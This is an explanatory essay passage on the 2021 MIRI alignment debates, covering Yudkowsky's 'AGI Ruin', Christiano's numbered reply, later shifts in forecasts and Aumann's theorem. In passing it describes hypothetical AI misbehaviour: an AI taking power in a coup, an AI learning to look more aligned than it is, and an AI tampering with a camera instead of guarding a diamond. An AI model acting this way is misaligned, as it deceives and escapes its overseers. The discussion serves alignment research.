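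Wei Dai also distinguished between explaining the background to a strategic problem, which he thought Yudkowsky did well, and choosing the strategy. Ngo had praised Yudkowsky mostly for explaining the background. Benson-Tilsen thought that being good at this was strong evidence of being good at choosing a strategy, but he agreed that people had deferred to Yudkowsky too much.

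## Who changed their mind, and what moved them

Participants in the 2021 conversations reported changes in their probabilities, their understanding of the other side's beliefs, and their research plans, though the changes in probability were mostly small. Each kind of change can happen without the others. A researcher may come to understand why Yudkowsky expects disaster and still give it a 20% chance. She may also drop a project because she noticed how vague it was while describing it to him, even if she accepted nothing he said in reply.

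### What moved Yudkowsky

Ngo opened the 14 September debate by saying that Christiano had pretty strong arguments for substantial AI progress before any takeoff driven by self-improvement. He asked how far those arguments had shifted Yudkowsky's probabilities. Yudkowsky replied, "I don't remember being shifted by Paul on this at all." He said he had "shifted a lot" over AlphaZero and the deep learning revolution, and asked what Christiano's arguments added to that.

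This is less dismissive than it sounds. Christiano published "Takeoff Speeds" in February 2018, about two months after DeepMind announced AlphaZero. If Yudkowsky had already seen AI advance quickly without improving itself, Christiano's argument for expecting this gave him little new reason to change his mind.

But the shift didn't bring him much closer to Christiano on takeoff. In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky wrote that reality had turned out more extreme than the position he had defended against Hanson. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to being far too strong for any human, without any program redesigning itself. This persuaded him that AI didn't need self-improvement to advance quickly, and it also made him surer that AI could leap ahead.

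His answer also fits badly with something he told Ngo about 45 minutes later. He complained that other people "insist on learning things the hard way" and then act surprised, whereas he changes his mind as soon as he can predict which way a lesson will shift his view. Yet by his own account, he learned only from the deep learning revolution that researchers could scale AI up without self-improvement.

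Yudkowsky added that if he had spent 2008 arguing with someone who expected faster progress than he did, he might have considered that possibility. So his opponents could affect what he thought about even when he didn't remember their arguments changing his mind. In the 2021 conversations, his clearest concession to Christiano was the "Bayes point" over EfficientZero, which both men considered small.

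### What Ngo took away

About forty minutes into the same debate, Ngo said he was "significantly less confident about how much we actually disagree", at least about how AI thinks. He had just learned that Yudkowsky was giving practical advice when he told people to prepare for a miracle. Ngo now understood Yudkowsky's view better but had not moved towards it. Yudkowsky replied that his model still ruled out something that Ngo's allowed. Ngo thought this was partly right, but said he had in mind a broad range of ways Yudkowsky could be wrong about consequentialism.

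Ngo gave a fuller account six months later in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. When Filan asked whether the conversations had changed his mind, Ngo named two things. While explaining his views on AI governance to Yudkowsky, he had realised they lacked a lot of detail. He decided that any optimism about governments had to rest on specific plans, and he had begun writing a research agenda on the subject. He described this as fleshing out his own views. His clearest change of plan therefore came from trying to explain his position to a sceptic, and it did not require him to agree with Yudkowsky about governments.

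Ngo had also underestimated how much Yudkowsky's position depended on a few deep abstractions that fitted together. He, Shah and others had tried hard to find the precise argument that led from utility functions to dangerous AI, and had failed. He now thought no such argument existed yet. In his reading, Yudkowsky used utility functions to point towards a future theory of intelligence that nobody could yet state exactly, just as scientists may see connections between ideas before they can make them rigorous. This explains why Ngo's questions in September got such unsatisfying answers. It also makes the position harder to test, because nobody can check the theory's steps until someone works them out.

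By March 2022, Ngo had concluded that more debate would probably run into the same differences over how far to trust abstractions. In a passage that a reader brought to MIRI's closing question session, he proposed trying to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview "deeply enough to rederive his conclusions". He hoped this would lead to new explanations of those conclusions, and then to clearer cruxes. He still thought that Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence were not too implausible, but not compelling enough to support as much as Yudkowsky based on them.

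In the interview with Filan, Ngo complained that many alignment researchers who work with machine learning don't take optimisation pressure seriously enough. He meant that training rewards whatever gets results, so if a researcher blocks one route to a dangerous goal, training may lead there by another. One of his examples was *myopia*, the idea of building an AI that cares only about its immediate task. If such an AI is highly competent over long periods, Ngo argued, something in its training must have pushed it towards achieving things over long periods, and he hadn't seen how it could learn this without also learning long-term goals.

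Ngo similarly objected that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Shah had raised with Yudkowsky, makes an AI uncertain about human preferences but doesn't explain what would make it care about them at all. These objections are close to Yudkowsky's, and Ngo could state them without appealing to anyone's special insight.

But he hadn't adopted the whole worldview. He said MIRI's people reasoned about minds so idealised that it was like designing a train by asking what happens near the speed of light. He also said he deferred "to a significant extent" to Cotra's report for his timelines, although Yudkowsky had attacked its method four months earlier.

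In June 2022 a commenter who had debated Yudkowsky, apparently Ngo, wrote that Yudkowsky's reasoning couldn't justify his level of confidence, because if Yudkowsky understood his ideas well enough to be that sure, he wouldn't find them so hard to explain. The commenter still thought the intuitions valuable, and said he had partly tried to be open about his pessimism towards other people's research. But he now wanted people who found the intuitions compelling to develop them, for example with toy models or by breaking consequentialism into simpler parts. In March Ngo had proposed that doubters like him do much of this work. A month after the comment, Ngo published his method for compromising between worldviews, which lets someone use Yudkowsky's advice without rederiving anything.

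### "AGI Ruin" and the complaint that nobody else had written it

The June comment was part of a larger exchange. That month Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which has 43 numbered points and three preliminary ones. He said he had failed several times to write a well-organised account of why AGI would kill everyone, so he was publishing a badly organised list of "individual rants" instead.

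Yudkowsky says in a preliminary point that he would accept a powerful AGI that performed some pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't require a proof of safety or an AI with perfect values. In the first group of points, he argues that people must get this right on the "first critical try", because they can learn from mistakes with weak systems but not from one that kills them. He cites AlphaZero in the first point as evidence that an AI doesn't slow down when it reaches human ability. In the longest group, he argues that current training methods won't produce the right goals and that people can't reliably check an AI smarter than they are.

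The last group of points is about the alignment field. In point 41 Yudkowsky wrote that reading the document couldn't make anyone a core alignment researcher. Such a person had to be able to write it unprompted, which apparently nobody else had done. He said he had tried to replace himself before his health got worse, but he was still the one writing the list. He concluded that humanity had only one person who could write it. In point 42 he said that surviving worlds have a written plan by this stage, and that he could immediately point to flaws in every plan in this one.

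Yudkowsky allowed that some people might understand the dangers but be unable to write clearly, though he wasn't hopeful about this. He gave less attention to other explanations. Researchers who disagreed with him about what was dangerous would have written a different list. Several commenters thought that many alignment researchers expected a slower takeoff, in which no single project gets far ahead, and so had little reason to think about pivotal acts. And someone who agreed with every point might still have considered other work more urgent.

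### Christiano's numbered reply

By 19 June, the day Garfinkel's post on deference came out, Christiano had replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, and warned that he mostly stated the disagreements without argument.

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on substantial points. Christiano thought AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity, perhaps in a sudden coup. He expected AI to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable in years rather than decades, and possibly in months. He agreed that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, a milder version of the "vast desert" remark that had annoyed Shimi. He also said Covid had made him less confident that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes. In 2019 he had given even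 odds that it would.

Christiano's first disagreement was that he thought Yudkowsky often conflated two claims. Christiano accepted that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejected the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Yudkowsky had written that people could gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, so he didn't hold the second claim in such an absolute form. The two disagreed about how much of that information would still apply to a dangerous AI.

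Because "AGI Ruin" numbers its points, Christiano could answer particular ones. In point 13, Yudkowsky considers an AI that learns to look more aligned than it is. He guesses that about half of the problems with superintelligence will first appear after this one does, so people won't see them in time. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die whatever the later problems are, and if they solve it, they can then study the later problems. This is a good answer if those problems appear while an AI is still weak enough to test safely, but Yudkowsky doubted that some of them would.

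Christiano also thought MIRI's failure to describe a corrigible AI mathematically was little evidence that corrigibility was unworkable, because MIRI would probably fail to solve most problems that established fields routinely solve.

Christiano saw no "particular reason to defer to Eliezer at all" on what a successful plan looks like. He answered point 41 of "AGI Ruin" directly in his last item. The Alignment Research Center had written a report on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. Christiano said it described at least ten difficulties as severe as the roughly twenty technical ones in "AGI Ruin", and that about half of the ten were new. For example, an AI trained to make a camera show a safe diamond might learn to tamper with the camera instead of guarding the diamond. Ngo had mentioned the same work in his March interview, before Yudkowsky's list came out. Christiano's examples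 are strong evidence that other people could find serious difficulties without Yudkowsky's prompting, though they don't show that anyone else could have written "AGI Ruin".

### What the numbers made possible

The live conversations had suffered from the lack of such a structure. On 14 September, after three hours, Ngo said that the format was reaching diminishing returns. Yudkowsky thought someone had to do the thankless job of stopping every digression into abstractions. Ngo wasn't so sure, because some of the abstractions seemed important to the argument. Both had a point, and in a live chat they couldn't argue about the abstractions without abandoning what else they had planned to discuss.

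Christiano numbered his points, so a reader could leave one unsettled and go on to the next. One researcher replied that they agreed with almost everything and listed seven exceptions out of the 46 items. One was disagreement 22, where Christiano had written that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it needed a superhuman understanding of much of the world. The researcher called "obsolete" a high bar. Christiano agreed that his claim was incorrect, since people and AI have different strengths and people could still add something. He marked the claim as retracted and kept the rest of the item.

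The change was small, but anyone can see exactly which claim he gave up and why. For the September logs, by contrast, Soares had to write separate notes to establish which of Ngo's questions nobody had answered.

Replies to Christiano's list also showed that other people had disagreements they hadn't published. One commenter had written a private list after reading "AGI Ruin" and found that eleven of the points on it were also on Christiano's. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, asked "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree until Christiano did. Another person replied that reading "AGI Ruin" had made alignment seem easier to them, the opposite of what Yudkowsky intended. They had expected a strong case for doom from him and had already allowed for it, so it was reasonable for them to become more optimistic when they were relieved to find no new kind of obstacle.

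A less experienced reader admitted being biased towards Yudkowsky for reasons unrelated to his arguments, such as having read more of his writing than anyone else's. Going through Christiano's items one by one moved this reader towards Christiano on some of them.

Christiano's list of 27 disagreements doesn't amount to 27 independent reasons to doubt Yudkowsky. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) traces them to three sources: takeoff speeds, the attitude to prosaic alignment, and what kind of debate people should have. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff, for example, will reject several of the items together. A later reviewer valued the list mainly as a reference for newcomers who imagined a single "safety" camp opposed to a camp of optimists. The reviewer also thought it showed that people can usefully state their beliefs without much justification.

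Christiano and Yudkowsky couldn't settle their disagreement about evidence by stating their beliefs. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky thought the past twenty years supported his way of thinking. If so, Christiano wrote, Yudkowsky should be able to make better predictions than people who think differently. If Yudkowsky's intuitions came from reasoning instead, they should settle the matter as two mathematicians would, by writing out the proofs. Ngo had also asked Yudkowsky for advance predictions in September.

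*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) goes back over the numbered points of "AGI Ruin" four years later. Its author had dismissed point 19, Yudkowsky's claim that nobody knows how to make an AI care about things in the world rather than its own data about them. The dismissal was based partly on a conversation with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A commenter objected that such a conversation can't show which of the two an AI cares about. The author still found Yudkowsky's point weak, but agreed that the section attacked a straw man and decided to remove the section.

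### Positions up to 2026

Christiano may have changed his forecast more than any concession in the logs suggests. In 2021 he gave about a 70% chance that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, who reported talking to him a few days earlier, said he now put the chance at only 40%. That moves the odds from 7 to 3 in favour to 2 to 3, a factor of 3.5, which is larger than the factor of two at stake in the Olympiad wager.

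The report is second-hand and gives no reason, so it doesn't show that Christiano has accepted Yudkowsky's theory. In 2021 he already expected a very fast takeoff if AGI came within ten years. If he now expects AGI sooner, that alone could have moved his forecast towards Yudkowsky's, without his accepting that self-improvement has a sharp threshold.

Commenters in the same thread also disputed who had predicted better. The author had written that Yudkowsky was surrounded by people who had forecast AI's course "pretty precisely". The commenter who reported the 40% said that this was basically just Christiano, who was only somewhat ahead and had made mistakes too. Another replied that several people had endorsed Christiano's forecasts at the time. They had found it completely implausible that an AI would become very powerful within months by improving itself, before anyone saw anything comparable,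 and said they would have predicted badly if they had deferred to what they understood MIRI to be saying. The first commenter withdrew "basically just" but still said that nobody had been precise, and welcomed a rewording.

Soares appears to have given up part of an argument while keeping its conclusion. In a 2022 discussion with Christiano about self-improvement, someone writing for MIRI's side, apparently Soares, guessed that he or Yudkowsky had confused the point where an AI becomes able to improve itself rapidly with whatever threshold humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't. He apologised and said self-improvement wasn't a crux for him, because he expected an AI to cross some threshold anyway. Christiano thought each step towards automating ordinary research made his gradual picture look better. Soares later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, and Aaronson (2026)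 announced a talk by him about the book that February.

Shah's changes were mostly in understanding. By the end of the November log, he could describe the problems MIRI saw in a way Soares called passable. In the March session, a reader asked the optimists for a detailed story of things going well. Someone, apparently Shah, offered a document from a few years before. The speaker said that it barely discussed how intelligence works, which he took to be the main disagreement, and that he would now write some of it differently. In June, Shah still put the chance of doom below 50%. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median for transformative AI to 2040, but there is no sign that Yudkowsky's essay was the reason.

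| Participant | View in the 2021 logs | Change admitted there | Later statements | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | AGI will almost certainly kill everyone, probably after a sudden jump | Deep learning had already shifted him a lot; he conceded a small point over EfficientZero | "AGI Ruin" (2022) and the 2025 book make the same forecast | Events moved him, and he didn't remember Christiano's arguments doing so |
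| Ngo | An AI could understand a great deal without having large goals | Less sure how much he disagreed with Yudkowsky; thought AI riskier than before | Better grasp of Yudkowsky's abstractions and new research on governance (March 2022) | His own views on governance proved too vague when he explained them |
| Christiano | About 70% for a four-year doubling first | AlphaZero was further ahead of trend than he had estimated, and the transformer counted against him | Retracted part of one objection (June 2022); 40% for a four-year doubling first (2026, second-hand) | A researcher's objection to one word; none reported for the 40% |
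| Shah | Powerful planners are dangerous, but doom is far from certain | Better grasp of MIRI's view | Chance of doom below 50% (June 2022) | He reported no change in probability |
| Soares | Close to Yudkowsky's | Ngo hadn't yet heard explicit reasons for two key claims | Self-improvement is not a crux (2022, apparently his); co-wrote the 2025 book | He or Yudkowsky had confused two thresholds |

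The table records what people said in public, so it may miss some changes of mind. Christiano's row would still suggest that he gives a four-year doubling a 70% chance if a commenter hadn't reported a recent conversation with him. Yudkowsky told Ngo only that the chance of a miracle saving humanity was below 10%, and said he probably wouldn't publish a figure if he had one. If his private figure later rose from 1% to 5%, readers would see no change. Readers also didn't know about the private list of objections to "AGI Ruin" until the list's author mentioned it.

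### Aumann's theorem and persistent disagreement

All of these people were clever, knew each other's arguments and talked for many hours, so it may seem that somebody must have been unreasonable. Robert Aumann, a mathematician and economist, proved a theorem in 1976 that appears to support this. It says that two people can't agree to disagree under the following conditions:

- They have a common prior, meaning that they would give the same probabilities if they had the same evidence.
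- They both revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule.
- Their current probabilities are common knowledge. Each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

If all this holds, their probabilities for any claim must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence:

P(claim | what Clara knows) = P(claim | what David knows).

Suppose Clara and David both start by giving an alignment method a 50% chance of working. Each privately runs a separate test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. Clara's test indicates that the method works, so she goes to 80%, while David's indicates that it fails, so he goes to 20%. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out the other's test result without an explanation of the test. The two results cancel, so both return to 50%.

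Now suppose that Clara starts at 90% and David at 10%. Their tests move them to about 97% and 3%. When they share the results, the two results cancel as before, and they return to 90% and 10%. They have shared all their evidence and made no mistakes, but they still disagree as much as they did at the start.

The second case is closer to the 2021 conversations. Yudkowsky and Christiano had read about the same apes, nuclear reactors and Go programs, but they started with different priors about whether intelligence has thresholds. Philosophers dispute whether rational people can start with different priors, and the participants had no agreed method for choosing between theirs.

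The other conditions failed too. Yudkowsky was unwilling to give figures, so his probabilities weren't common knowledge. Shah had heard the 99.99% estimate of doom only second-hand. The participants also didn't trust each other to reason as the theorem requires. Yudkowsky thought most effective altruists were bad at explicit epistemology, and Christiano doubted that Yudkowsky could state his opponents' views in terms they would accept. Someone who thinks another person reasons badly can't treat that person's number the way Clara treated David's.

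Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in 2008, proved a related result in a 2002 paper. He showed that two people who share common priors and reason perfectly can't publicly predict which way the other will disagree. If Clara expected David's next estimate to be lower than hers, she would already have lowered her own. In the MIRI channels, anyone could have predicted that Yudkowsky's next estimate would be the gloomier one, so the theorem's conditions clearly weren't met. The theorem doesn't show whose reasoning or starting beliefs were at fault.

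Aumann's theorem is also about all-things-considered views, meaning what people believe after taking other people's opinions into account. In the logs, people were mostly explaining the views they held before making that adjustment, and two rational people can differ on those indefinitely. Ngo could keep arguing that AI might be safe while privately allowing for the chance that Yudkowsky was right. A disagreement reflects badly on someone only if he also ignores other people's opinions in deciding what to believe, without a good reason to think them less reliable. Yudkowsky came closest to admitting that he did this when he refused to treat Humbali as an epistemic peer, but he had invented Humbali to argue badly, so the refusal doesn't show how much weight he gave to Christiano's opinions.
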